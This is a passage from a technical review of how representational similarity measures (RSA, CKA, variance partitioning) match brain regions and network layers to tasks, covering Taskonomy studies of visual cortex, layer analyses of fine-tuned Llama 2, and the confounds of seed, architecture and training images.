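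The Taskonomy networks that Wang and colleagues used had trained only on indoor scenes and performed worse on the new photographs, particularly the outdoor ones. The scores were also low in absolute terms because each person saw most images only once. Predicting one person's responses from those of the other two gave an average correlation of only about 0.1 across voxels.

Wang and colleagues then asked whether related tasks predict the same parts of the brain. For each network, they listed how well it predicted every voxel, then clustered the networks by the similarity of these lists. The clusters resembled the 2D, 3D and semantic groups from transfer learning and were similar in all three people. This supports the use of task groups in the 2021 study. Wang and colleagues declined to name new functional regions from their maps because they first wanted experiments to test whether a region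 responds when specific properties of the images are manipulated.

### What single neurons show

A voxel combines the activity of many neurons, so an fMRI result may not hold for individual cells. Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, recorded from single neurons in two monkeys as they viewed thousands of grayscale photographs from ImageNet. They analyzed 342 neurons in V1 and 202 in V4, a region in the middle of the ventral stream.

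They used 23 Taskonomy networks and an untrained one. For each network, they looked for the layer and image size that best predicted the neurons' responses, instead of always using the end of the encoder. They also prevented the regression from combining activations from different image positions, so that it could not add spatial processing that the network had not done.

The choice of task hardly mattered in V1. The best three networks, each from a different group, were trained on semantic segmentation, distance estimation and 2D segmentation, and their correlations with the neurons' average responses were 0.690, 0.690 and 0.689. The task mattered more in V4, where scene classification (0.412) and object classification (0.409) did best, followed by several 3D tasks, while 2D edge detection did no better than the untrained network.

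To measure this difference, Cadena and colleagues calculated how far each group closed the gap between the untrained network and the best group. In V1, the typical network in every group closed at least 74% of the gap. In V4, the typical 2D network closed only 16%.

They also tested whether other tasks explain something in V4 that semantic tasks don't, a test similar in purpose to variance partitioning. Predicting the neurons from two networks always worked better than using either alone, by 3.9% on average in V4. Pairing a network with an exact copy of itself, or with the untrained network, helped less. But when they started with the scene and object classifiers together, adding a third network improved the prediction by only 0.4% on average and never by more than 1.1%. Most of what the 2D and 3D networks contributed can therefore also come from semantic training, so the improvement from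 pairing networks is weak evidence that V4 has 2D and 3D functions as well as semantic ones. A retrained copy of the scene classifier would have been a stronger control than an exact copy, but only one trained network is available for each task.

The V4 result contradicts the 2021 map, in which edge detection was the best match for hV4, the human counterpart. Cadena and colleagues suggest that fMRI averages away the more complex properties of individual neurons and leaves something closer to the output of a 2D network. The two studies also differ in species, images, similarity measure and choice of layers, so we can't tell which difference is responsible. A fair test would apply both ways of choosing layers to the same recordings.

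Work on mice suggests that the choice of layers can have a large effect. Conwell, Buice and colleagues (2020), in *Model Zoology and Neural Taskonomy for Better Characterizing Mouse Visual Cortex*, compared the RDMs of 21 Taskonomy networks with those of more than 8,200 neurons responding to 118 natural images. The network trained on 2D segmentation matched best. With only the end of the encoder, its average R² was 0.046, while the worst task, room layout, had almost zero. With all the encoder's layers in the regression, 2D segmentation rose to 0.092 and the worst task to 0.022. Conwell and colleagues reported apparent differences in which tasks suited which regions as possible signs of specialization, but they warn that many of these differences became trivial when the regression included all the layers.

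The training images also mattered. In the monkey study, every network trained on ImageNet predicted V4 better than the best Taskonomy network, with correlations of up to 0.479. This is unsurprising, because the monkeys had seen ImageNet photographs. Cadena and colleagues assume that testing on unfamiliar images lowered the scores of all the Taskonomy networks equally. If it lowered the score for scene classification more than for edge detection, which seems plausible, the semantic networks' true lead in V4 would be larger than measured.

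The human and monkey studies both support a less detailed map than the one Dwivedi and colleagues drew. Beyond the early regions, networks that represent surfaces or categories usually match the cortex better than networks that represent flat image properties. The main exception is hV4. The evidence that early regions specialize in 2D tasks is weaker because it depends on which layers researchers compare.

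### Tasks missing from the map

No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the 2021 map with new images and several training runs per task. Other work suggests tasks that a new version should include.

Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Dwivedi and Roig that the OPA's representation correlated more highly with that of a network trained to predict possible walking paths through a room. None of the 18 networks in the 2021 study was trained on this task, and the 3D networks may have matched the OPA partly because walking paths depend on the room's shape.

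Another candidate task is judging one's own movement, which has to be tested with video rather than still photographs of rooms. *STSBench*, a 2026 paper on recordings from the dorsal stream, reports that Mineault and colleagues compared networks trained to recognize actions with one trained to estimate self-motion and concluded that the dorsal stream is optimized for self-motion.

Researchers can also look for functions without choosing candidate tasks in advance. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) broke brain responses down into a few recurring patterns and examined which images produced each one. In the ventral stream, the patterns corresponded to faces, scenes, bodies, food and words. In a third pathway along the side of the brain, they included group interactions, hand actions and spaces within reach. None of the Taskonomy tasks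 involves people interacting, so the 2021 study could not have identified the processing of group interactions as a function.

### One objective or many?

Several studies show that a network can resemble a region without having been trained on the region's supposed task. These results challenge the reading of the map as evidence that each region developed to perform its best-matching task.

Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, trained networks to tell individual images apart without category labels. These networks matched the human ventral stream as closely as networks trained to name categories did. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, identified the units in such networks that responded selectively to faces or scenes,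 much as neuroscientists locate the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area. The units reproduced most of the known response patterns of those two regions, including their different preferences for curved shapes and spatial layout.

In a 2023 preprint, *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, Finzi, Margalit and colleagues extended the argument to whole visual streams. They found that networks trained for the behavior associated with each stream predicted brain responses poorly. A single network trained without labels did better, and it also reproduced the separation between streams. Its training added one constraint that encouraged neighboring units to respond alike. The 2025 preprint *Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective* likewise traces both object and motion recognition to one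 objective, learning how the world changes over time.

However, *ReGraph* (2026) describes a model by Choi and colleagues with one pathway trained to direct attention in space and another trained to recognize objects. The first corresponded to the human dorsal stream and the second to the ventral stream. Since models trained on either one or two tasks can reproduce this division, the division alone can't show how many tasks shaped the cortex.

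Xie and colleagues suggest why networks trained on different tasks may fit the ventral stream almost equally well. Their training images varied in many ways at once, including the object's position, rotation and category. A network trained to estimate only one of these also learned to represent the others. If the brain learns similarly, a region could represent categories well even if recognizing them was never its main objective.

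Such overlap between networks complicates variance partitioning. Mahner and colleagues found that features shared by many vision networks predict activity in the monkey inferior temporal cortex well, and they cite earlier evidence that shared features fit the human visual cortex better than features specific to one network. Unique variance leaves out these shared features. In a region where they account for most of the match, the task with the largest unique variance may rank first because of a small and less brain-like part of its network's representation.

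## What has the method shown about artificial networks?

Researchers have mostly used the method to compare artificial networks whose tasks they already knew, unlike in the visual cortex, where they used task-trained networks to investigate regions whose function was uncertain. They wanted to find the depth at which different tasks begin to produce different representations. The most detailed results come from a 2019 study of image networks and a 2024 study of a language model.

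### Early layers match every task

Dwivedi and Roig compared their 20 Taskonomy networks after each of the encoder's four blocks of layers and at its compressed output. All the networks had very similar RDMs after the first block. The similarity fell with depth, and at the output the networks formed the 2D, 3D and semantic groups.

They also computed RDMs directly from the correct answers for each task. These RDMs grouped the tasks by answer format instead of by task type. The three groups therefore reflect what the networks learned rather than similarities between the correct answers.

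Networks trained on different tasks are highly similar after the first block, so an early layer can match all of them without indicating a particular task. Suppose an unknown layer scores 0.95 with the first block of an edge detector, 0.94 with that of a scene classifier and 0.94 with that of a distance estimator. These scores show only that the layer does the kind of early processing that all three tasks use. To point to a particular task, one network would have to score clearly higher than the others, and here the edge detector leads by only 0.01.

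A researcher can judge whether a lead is large enough to matter by comparing it with the differences between networks trained with different seeds. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, did this for small networks with four hidden layers. Each network learned to calculate the electric potential at any point on a square, given a charge at a fixed position. The tasks differed only in the position of the charge, and for each position they trained four networks with different seeds.

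They measured similarity with a version of CCA that adds up the correlations between two layers, which gives roughly the number of dimensions that the layers share. They then defined a layer's *specificity* as

specificity = |same-task similarity − different-task similarity| / same-task similarity

averaged over the distances between charges. For example, if networks with the same task score 0.90 and networks with different tasks score 0.88, the specificity is 2%. If the scores are 0.60 and 0.42, it is 30%, although both scores are lower. A layer with a specificity near zero is *general*, because changing the task makes no more difference than changing the seed.

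In networks with 20 units per layer, the first two layers were general and the next two were progressively more specific. The third layer was highly specific in narrow networks but quite general in networks of medium width, so a layer's position doesn't determine how specific it is, even when the tasks and the number of layers stay the same.

Magill and colleagues checked their similarity measure against transfer learning. They moved layers from one trained network into another, froze them and retrained the rest on a different charge position. The two methods gave the same trends, and the similarity measure was several orders of magnitude faster. Xie and colleagues compared tasks and seeds in the same way in image networks, and also found little difference between tasks before the late layers.

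These results leave open whether the task causes the similarity. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, using pictures that each had a digit, a geometric shape and a color. They trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on identical pictures and changed only the labels. In the least related pairs, one network named the shape and the other named the digit. In other pairs, the labels shared one attribute, such as shape and digit for one network and shape and color for the other. In the most related pairs, both networks named all three attributes. The CKA between the two networks' final representations increased with the overlap between their tasks.

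This directly supports the premise that related tasks shape similar representations. However, the number of classes also increased with the overlap, from 8 or 10 in the least related pairs to 800 in the most related. Networks that must distinguish 800 classes have to keep more information about each image, which might make their representations more similar whatever the classes are. Comparing pairs with the same number of classes but different overlap would separate the two explanations.

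### Does the most similar network transfer best?

Dwivedi and Roig wanted to predict which trained network would be the best starting point for learning a new task. For each of 17 tasks, they ranked the other networks by RSA and by how well those networks had transferred to the task in the original Taskonomy experiments. The rank correlation averaged 0.76 across the tasks.

| Where RSA's first choice ranked in transfer | Tasks (of 17) | Expected from a random choice |
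|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 1.1 |
| In the top three | 14 | 3.2 |
| In the top five | 16 | 5.3 |

The last column assumes a choice among the 16 other tasks. RSA did much better than chance in every row, but the top row is the most relevant to identifying a layer's function. Each group contains several tasks, so a method that could recognize only the right group would often get a match in the top five.

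A perfect correlation was also unlikely because transfer between two tasks may work better in one direction than the other, while the RSA score is the same in both directions.

Small reference networks would take less computing to train, so Dwivedi and Roig trained small ones for 14 of the tasks, with encoders of only five layers and about 10,000 training photographs of a single building. Each small network gave nearly the same ranking of the 20 large networks as the large network for the same task did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.85. Dwivedi and Roig report that the agreement was closest for 2D tasks, where Pearson's correlation was above 0.97 for all but one. For some 3D tasks it was only slightly above 0.77. The agreement also tended to be higher when the small network's output looked more like the correct answer, which makes sense because a network that hasn't learned a task is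 a poor reference for it.

Most of the other choices they varied had little effect. A ranking made using 400 or more images correlated above 0.99 with one made using 2,000. When they stopped training a small network a tenth of the way through, its ranking correlated at 0.88 with the final one. Halfway through, the correlation was above 0.99. But two rankings can correlate at 0.85 even when different networks rank first.

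### A test with a known answer

Dwivedi and Roig also matched a network whose task they already knew to the reference networks. They trained a small network for semantic segmentation on Pascal VOC, a different collection of photographs. If RSA identifies tasks, the closest match should have been the Taskonomy network also trained on semantic segmentation.

The networks trained on object classification, scene classification, occlusion edges and surface normals all scored higher than the network trained on the target's own task. A researcher who didn't know that task would have named the wrong one. Most 2D networks scored low, however, so the method did exclude most tasks of the wrong type.

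Dwivedi and Roig think the different images were probably responsible. Arguably, the two networks also had different tasks with the same name, since labelling the pixels of a room differs from labelling those of a street or a field. Either way, the name of the best-matching task can't be taken literally when the target and the references learned from different images.

The error didn't matter for choosing a starting point. The researchers initialized a full-sized encoder from each Taskonomy network, trained it on Pascal VOC and measured how well the predicted regions overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

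| Starting point | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Scene classification | 0.653 |
| Occlusion edges | 0.650 |
| Object classification | 0.649 |
| Semantic segmentation | 0.649 |
| Random weights | 0.608 |
| Autoencoding (reproducing the image) | 0.590 |
| Vanishing points | 0.589 |

The first four scores are within 0.004 of each other, so another seed could easily change their order. The networks with low similarity did worse than random weights. RSA therefore separated useful starting points from harmful ones, but the experiment is not evidence that it ranked the useful ones correctly.

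### Deciding which layers tasks should share

If networks for two tasks have similar early layers, a single network might use the same early layers for both. Dwivedi and Roig suggested using RSA to decide where the tasks should separate. *Branched Multi-Task Networks* (Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues, 2019) automated this.

They first train a separate network for each task, using the same encoder design. After each block of layers, they compare the networks' RDMs by Spearman's correlation and define the dissimilarity of two tasks as 1 minus that correlation. They consider every tree in which the tasks start on a common trunk and split into branches. A tree's score at a given depth is the largest dissimilarity within each branch, averaged over the branches. They add up the scores over all depths and, among the trees that stay within a limit on network size, choose the one with the lowest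 total.

For example, suppose three tasks must split into two branches after the last block. The correlations are 0.8 between semantic segmentation and instance segmentation (separating individual objects), 0.6 between instance segmentation and distance estimation, and 0.5 between semantic segmentation and distance estimation. Grouping the two segmentation tasks gives an average dissimilarity of (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.10 across the branches. The other two groupings give 0.20 and 0.25, so the segmentation tasks share a branch.

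Vandenhende and colleagues tested the procedure with those three tasks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and with five varied tasks on Taskonomy. The table gives the number of parameters in millions and the average change in performance compared with separate networks.

| Design | Cityscapes size | Cityscapes change | Taskonomy size | Taskonomy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 138 | 0 | 224 | 0 |
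| One encoder for all tasks | 92 | −3.3% | 130 | −22.5% |
| Small branched network | 107 | −2.7% | 174 | −11.9% |
| Medium branched network | 114 | −1.8% | 188 | −12.7% |
| Large branched network | 116 | −1.0% | 196 | −4.9% |

On Cityscapes, the paper trained every tree that separates the tasks somewhere in the last three blocks, and the tree selected using RSA was usually the best for its size. On Taskonomy, the paper compared RSA with an older method that groups tasks by whether the same images are easy or hard for them. Networks of the same three sizes built with that older method lost 24.5%, 48.3% and 8.5%.

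These experiments show that tasks with similar representations at some depth can share layers there with less loss of performance than tasks with dissimilar ones, which a similarity score alone can't establish. But in the large Taskonomy network, sharing raised the error in distance estimation by about 23%, even though semantic segmentation and edge detection improved. Two layers with similar RDMs may still differ in details that matter for one of the tasks.

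The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) describes two later methods that found the branches without RSA. Both optimize the network's structure directly and don't need similarity scores calculated in advance.

### Matching the layers of a language model

Developers first *pretrain* a language model such as Llama 2, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. They can then *fine-tune* it by training it further on examples of what they want it to do. In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) studied what happens inside the model when it is fine-tuned on many tasks.

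They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 32 layers of 4,096 units. Their data came from Flan, a collection of more than 60 datasets for language tasks such as translation, summarization and sentiment analysis. Each example begins with a written instruction. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on all the tasks together and a separate copy on each task alone. The single-task copies, called control models, serve as the reference networks.

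For each task, they gave that task's instructions to a target model and to the task's own control. They recorded the last token's activations at every layer and calculated linear CKA between the same layers of the two models. They did this for two target models, the original pretrained model and the multi-task model.

The pretrained model was very similar to the controls in early layers and generally less similar in later ones. Similarity stayed high for sentiment analysis and for answering factual questions, but was low for translation, summarization and reading comprehension. Zhao and colleagues conclude that pretraining already encodes the first kind of task well, whereas the second kind needs fine-tuning.

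For the multi-task model, they divide the layers into three groups:

| Layers | Similarity to the single-task controls | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | For many tasks, lower than the pretrained model's | Shared: general representations for all tasks |
| 10–15 | High for every task | Transitional: representations become task-specific |
| 16–32 | Still high, though somewhat less so | Refining: representations develop toward the answer |

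They also present evidence of a change in layers 10 to 15 that doesn't depend on the controls. Inputs from different types of task formed more distinct clusters there in the multi-task model than in the pretrained one, and the multi-task model's activations began to vary along more dimensions. In the same layers, the multi-task model's similarity to the controls became more strongly correlated with how difficult a task's text was to read. They use reading difficulty as a rough measure of specialized vocabulary.

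### Do the three groups of layers hold up?

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model of one size, left out programming tasks and used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adds small adjustments to the model's weights. They don't discuss the objections below, which follow from the study's design and results.

All the models started from the same weights. The single-task controls were still very similar to the pretrained model in the early layers, so fine-tuning had hardly changed them there. This makes the multi-task model's low scores in layers 1 to 9 difficult to interpret. Zhao and colleagues reason that the controls are specialized, so a model that differs from them must be more general, but the controls' early layers had changed too little to be specialized. The multi-task model may just have moved further from the shared starting weights. It trained for up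 to 100,000 steps on four processors, while each control trained for up to 10,000 steps on one. If they all used the full number of steps, the multi-task model saw 40 times as many examples as each control.

Other studies confirm that fine-tuning tends to leave early layers almost unchanged. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) compared BERT before and after fine-tuning. In the larger model, the similarity of the average activations began near 1.0 and dropped most clearly after layer 10. Some of this pattern would appear even if fine-tuning changed every layer's weights by the same amount, because changes in earlier layers also affect the layers after them.

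The word "shared" also describes opposite findings in the two main studies. The early layers of the Taskonomy networks appear to be shared because networks trained on different tasks are similar there. Zhao and colleagues call the early layers of Llama 2 shared because the multi-task model and the controls are less similar there. If high and low similarity scores can both support the same conclusion, the scores alone are weak evidence for it.

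Zhao and colleagues compare each control with the multi-task model only on instructions for that control's own task. Suppose the translation control scores 0.95 in layer 12 on translation instructions. If the sentiment control would score 0.94 on the same instructions, the match has almost nothing to do with translation. If it would score 0.60, the match is strong evidence of something specific to translation. Zhao and colleagues can't distinguish these cases because they never score two controls on the same inputs.

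Differences in CKA between tasks are also hard to interpret. Flan has ten differently worded templates for each dataset. If a layer's activations group the inputs mainly by template, almost any two versions of Llama 2 will group them the same way, and CKA will be high. The score could then vary between tasks because the templates are more varied for some tasks than for others.

The controls and the multi-task model all learned to follow an instruction and give a short answer in the style of Flan, while the pretrained model had only learned to continue text. A layer that represents "answer this instruction now" would therefore make the multi-task model resemble every control more than the pretrained model does. Layers 10 to 15 show this pattern. Zhao and colleagues take similarity to every control as a sign of task-specific information, but a layer that does the same thing for every task would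 also produce it.

Their own results provide a partial test. They held seven tasks out of the multi-task model's fine-tuning, including math problems and judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and trained a control for each. In the middle and later layers, the multi-task model still matched these controls better than the pretrained model did. Since it couldn't have learned anything specific to these tasks during fine-tuning, this part of the increase must come from something more general.

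However, its similarity to the seven controls varied widely, and Zhao and colleagues could no longer identify a transitional group of layers. If the controls' common training fully explained the similarity, the scores should have been as consistently high as they were for the tasks in the training data. Something specific to the trained tasks therefore probably also contributes, but seven tasks are too few to be sure, and they may be unusual in other ways.

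The scores may be inflated because the study uses ordinary CKA instead of the debiased version. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, the formula for unrelated layers gives about 0.80, although it probably overstates the inflation for real units. Zhao and colleagues found no clear relationship between CKA and the number of inputs for a task, which suggests that the bias isn't the main cause of the differences between tasks. But inflation grows with the number of dimensions along which the activations vary, and in the multi-task model that number increased in the same layers where similarity to the controls was high. Shuffling the inputs at each layer would show how much the bias raises the scores.

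The results still support the simpler claim that fine-tuning Llama 2 on many tasks changes its middle and later layers in ways that resemble fine-tuning on a single task. They don't establish that layers 1 to 9 became more general, or that layers 10 to 15 contain a different kind of information for each task.

### Newer models

Researchers have since studied newer language and multimodal models, but no study seems to have repeated the full comparison with a separate control for each of dozens of tasks. The closest is *RECALL* (2025), which fine-tuned copies of a language model on tasks including sentiment analysis, reading comprehension, medical questions and translation, in order to merge them into one model that keeps all their skills. It compared the copies directly with one another, layer by layer. They remained similar in early layers and diverged in deeper ones, and copies trained on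 more closely related tasks stayed more similar in the middle and upper layers.

This resembles what Dwivedi and Roig found, but the early layers are similar for a different reason. The Taskonomy networks developed similar early layers through separate training on different tasks, whereas the fine-tuned language models started as copies with the same weights. *RECALL* could therefore compare activations by cosine similarity, which only makes sense if each unit has the same role in both models.

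Other recent work divides a single model into stages without any reference networks. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct the same question in different languages. With depth, the similarity between inputs with unrelated content fell and then rose, while the similarity between versions of the same question rose and then fell. This suggests that the middle layers represent the content of a question more than its language. The pattern is consistent with three stages, but the comparison cannot link a layer to a particular task because it included no networks trained on particular tasks.

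*Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) did something similar with Qwen-2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which processes images and video as well as text. It gave the model instructions for different tasks and compared the resulting activations at 29 depths. The similarity between activations was about the same for all the instructions in early layers, varied more in the middle and became more uniform again toward the end. Because such a pattern might reflect the meaning of the instructions' words instead of what the tasks require, the paper also measured how similar the instructions are as text. The same check would be useful for the Llama 2 study, where tasks and wording vary together.

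*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) shows how to make fine-tuned models more comparable. It notes that published models differ in too many ways to attribute a difference between them to one feature of their training. It therefore fine-tuned pairs of models from Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B, using the same examples, number of updates and other settings within each pair. Both models in a pair had to give the same answers in the same four formats. The only difference was that one received the format's name in ordinary language and the other received a meaningless code. The study used three seeds for each version. It measured which next token the models favored instead of the similarity of their representations, but the same design would suit CKA.

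Disabling parts of a network provides independent evidence about how layers differ with depth. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks with three hidden layers to calculate five functions of two numbers, such as a + b and ab. They silenced one weight at a time and measured how much each answer changed. Weights in early layers tended to affect several functions, while those in deeper layers were more likely to affect only one.

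In the networks Shi and colleagues studied, specialization in the deepest layer depended on a penalty that encourages the network to use fewer connections. Without the penalty, the median scores of the three layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28, on a scale where higher values mean that weights matter for fewer functions. With a strong penalty, the deepest layer reached 0.88. The networks were very small, so the numbers may not carry over to larger ones. Representations usually diverge with depth when separate networks learn separate tasks, but this result is a reason not to assume that deeper layers of a multi-task network always specialize.

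### Combining noise ceilings and variance partitioning

No comparison between networks seems to have used both noise ceilings and variance partitioning. Magill and colleagues and Xie and colleagues compared different tasks with different seeds, which serves the purpose of a ceiling, but they didn't partition variance. Thorat and colleagues used both methods, but their target was the human visual cortex. They calculated the ceiling's lower bound with the same non-negative regression they used for their networks, so the ceiling and the scores are on the same scale.

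A hypothetical example shows why both would be useful. Suppose a researcher gives every model the same mixture of inputs from all the tasks and computes an RDM for layer 12 of each. Suppose also that retrained copies of the multi-task Llama 2 give a lower bound of R² = 0.80.

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Translation control | 0.70 |
| Pretrained model | 0.60 |
| Pretrained model and summarization control | 0.74 |
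| All three | 0.76 |

The translation control alone reaches 0.70/0.80 = 88% of the lower bound, but this is not by itself strong evidence that the layer serves translation. The pretrained model already explains 0.60, and adding the summarization control raises this to 0.74. The translation control then adds only 0.02, so most of its match would come from the common starting point and from what it shares with the summarization control. If it added 0.10 instead, the layer would have a substantial resemblance to the translation control that neither of the other models could explain.

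## What happens when architecture, training data or test images differ?

The Taskonomy networks differ in little besides their tasks, but networks in ordinary use usually differ in other ways too. If all the references learned from photographs of rooms and the target learned from photographs of animals, every score will probably fall, but the ranking may stay the same. If the references differ from one another, some can score higher for reasons unrelated to their tasks. A researcher can trust the ranking only if such effects are small compared with the effect of the task.

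### How much does the seed matter?

The smallest difference between two networks is the seed. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of each of two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights. Copies of the same design were almost equally accurate (84.4% to 85.9% for a nine-layer design). The researchers then computed an RDM for every layer of every copy, using the same 1,000 test images, 100 from each of ten categories. For each pair of copies, they squared the Pearson correlation between the RDMs of the same layer to get the share of variance that the two RDMs have in common.

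The copies had very similar RDMs in the first layer, but the shared variance fell with depth, to 44% in the nine-layer design and 71% in the seven-layer one. In ten copies of AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, the shared variance was lowest in the sixth layer, at 62%, and rose to 84% in the second-to-last. Training pairs of networks on separate images of the same ten categories reduced their agreement about as much as changing the seed did.

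In the late layers of the nine-layer design, a layer resembled other layers in its own copy more than it resembled the same layer in another copy. CKA showed the reverse for layer 7 of BERT, so a researcher can't assume that differences between layers are larger than differences between seeds.

Most of the disagreement came from the positions of individual images within their categories. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared the RDMs of the ten averages, the shared variance in the last layer rose from 44% to 88%. Learning to name categories forces a network to separate cats from trucks, but it hardly constrains which cats lie close to each other. Comparing category averages would therefore remove much of the seed's influence, but it would also remove differences within categories, such as how far away each cat is, that may be needed to distinguish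 one candidate task from another.

Even a reference network with the target's own task, architecture and training images would have an R² of only 0.44 with the target, because their seeds differ. Under the idealized assumptions behind the noise-ceiling formulas, averaging the RDMs of four such networks would raise this to 0.59, averaging ten would raise it to 0.63, and averaging more could not raise it above 0.66. With only one copy per task, a network trained on the wrong task could easily rank first if its true match is only slightly weaker than that of the right network.

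These percentages depend on the training recipe. Dropout, which randomly turns off units during training, raised the shared variance in the last layer of the nine-layer design to 65%. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of the seed for the recipe they use.

Taskonomy offers only one network per task. Cadena and colleagues argue that this matters little for their study of monkeys, because early and middle layers predicted the neurons best. The AlexNet layer that best predicted V4, for example, was the third, where Mehrer and colleagues found more than 95% shared variance. Cadena and colleagues also had several tasks in each group, which averages out some of the seed's effect. Their argument about layers doesn't apply to the 2021 map of the human visual cortex, because Dwivedi and colleagues used the last two layers of each encoder.

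### Do similarity scores reflect architecture?

Neuroscientists have sometimes used similarity scores to draw conclusions about the brain's architecture, for instance that it relies on recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into earlier processing. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this reasoning in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with artificial networks with known architectures.

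Han and colleagues used six image classifiers. Three were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and one was recurrent. The fifth was a transformer, which lets every patch of the image draw information from every other patch. The sixth was an MLP-Mixer, which combines patches differently. Each network served in turn as the target, and all six were candidates. The candidate with the target's architecture had a different seed, except when the target was the MLP-Mixer, which was compared with itself. Han and colleagues compared responses to 3,200 images of synthetic objects and used only 3,000 units from each target layer, as if they had recorded from a sample of its cells.

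With linear regression, the target's own architecture usually scored highest, but another architecture did better for several layers of three of the targets. One of these targets was ResNet18, a convolutional network without recurrent connections, yet the recurrent network matched some of its layers best. A researcher who didn't know the target's architecture would have concluded that it was recurrent.

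With CKA, the right architecture always scored highest, although sometimes by a small margin. The margins grew when Han and colleagues included all the target's units. This success is a problem for anyone who wants to match a layer to a task. All six networks had learned the same task from the same images, and CKA still favored the one with the target's architecture. A reference network can therefore gain from sharing the target's architecture whatever its own task is. (Some of the gap between architectures may come from ordinary CKA's bias, which depends on layer size.)

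The references need to share more with the target than its broad class. In a second experiment, Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, excluding any candidate with the same design as the target. The two classes' similarity scores overlapped heavily in almost every layer. With CKA, the classes did not differ significantly for 7 of the 18 layers of ResNet34 and 7 of the 24 layers of a large transformer. The specific design a researcher picks can therefore matter more than whether it is convolutional.

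Storrs and colleagues compared how well nine networks matched the human inferior temporal cortex, before and after fitting weights to the features within each layer. Before fitting, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than people differ in how well other people's data predict theirs, but no pair did afterwards. Architectures that matched the cortex better with random weights also tended to match it better after training, with a correlation of 0.49 before fitting but only 0.07 after it. The nine architectures apparently learned similar features in different proportions, and fitting corrected the proportions.

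Fitting lets one network match quite different targets, which limits its use as a way to remove the influence of architecture. Storrs and colleagues fitted the same nine networks to V1, and all nine predicted it well. Yet V1 and the inferior temporal cortex arrange the images differently. An individual's RDM for one region correlated on average at 0.38 with the group's RDM for that region and at only 0.16 with the group's RDM for the other. If a network can fit both regions after reweighting, a good fit is weak evidence of which task either region serves. Storrs and colleagues also had only one trained copy of each architecture, so they couldn't separate the effect of architecture from that of the random seed.

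### Training images and objectives

Training images may matter more than architecture. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell and colleagues (2024) chose models to compare one property at a time. Their preprint, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, reports results for 224 models and a large human fMRI dataset. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted high-level visual cortex almost equally well when other factors were the same. So did networks with very different objectives, such as telling images apart and matching images with captions. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), the most consistent influence that Conwell and colleagues found was the variety of a model's training images.

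Differences in training images could mislead someone trying to infer a brain region's task from how well networks match it. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* compared networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, trained on objects, places or faces, with brain regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. The networks trained on objects or places generally predicted the regions' responses better than the one trained on faces. The face network had also seen a much narrower range of images, which could explain its low scores, so the scores alone don't show that recognizing faces is a poor description of what these regions do.

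It is hard to change a classifier's training images without also changing its task, because each image collection has its own labels. Taskonomy attaches many kinds of labels to the same photographs, so networks can be trained on different tasks with the same images. Self-supervised learning needs no labels, which makes it possible to keep the task and change the images. Konkle and Alvarez did this by training networks to tell images apart on several collections, including objects and scenes. They had to change the random crops and color shifts applied during training to suit every collection, so they also retrained their ImageNet network to keep these changes from causing differences between it and the new networks.

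In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, an AlexNet that learned to tell individual ImageNet photographs apart predicted the mouse visual cortex better than an AlexNet that learned to classify them. However, the first network's training also altered the images in more varied ways, including random changes of color. When a third AlexNet learned to classify photographs altered in the same ways, the alterations alone did not improve the match, which makes the objective a more likely cause.

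The training objective matters in other comparisons too. *Only Brains Align with Brains* cites an RSA study by Sartzetaki and colleagues that found training for semantic objectives was key to matching both ventral and dorsal regions. Conwell and colleagues' near-equal scores for different objectives are compatible with this finding, because objectives such as matching captions and telling photographs apart both produce general-purpose representations. Candidate tasks can differ much more. In monkey V4, for example, networks trained on scene classification matched clearly better than networks trained on edge detection, with the same architecture and photographs.

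A researcher can therefore expect the training task to affect similarity scores noticeably when the candidate tasks are as different as those involving edges and scenes. When the tasks are more alike, a difference in training images could easily affect the scores more than the task does.

### Does the ranking hold for other images?

The test images can also change the result, even if the networks stay the same. Dwivedi and Roig's rankings hardly changed when they added photographs, but all the photographs were of building interiors. Adding more images of the same kind makes a ranking more precise but doesn't show that it would hold for street scenes or animals.

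Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether similarities between models stay consistent across image sets. They used 64 vision models and 23 image sets, which ranged from everyday objects to flowers, aircraft and medical scans. For each image set, they calculated linear CKA between every pair of models, which gives 2,016 scores. They then correlated these scores between every pair of image sets. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

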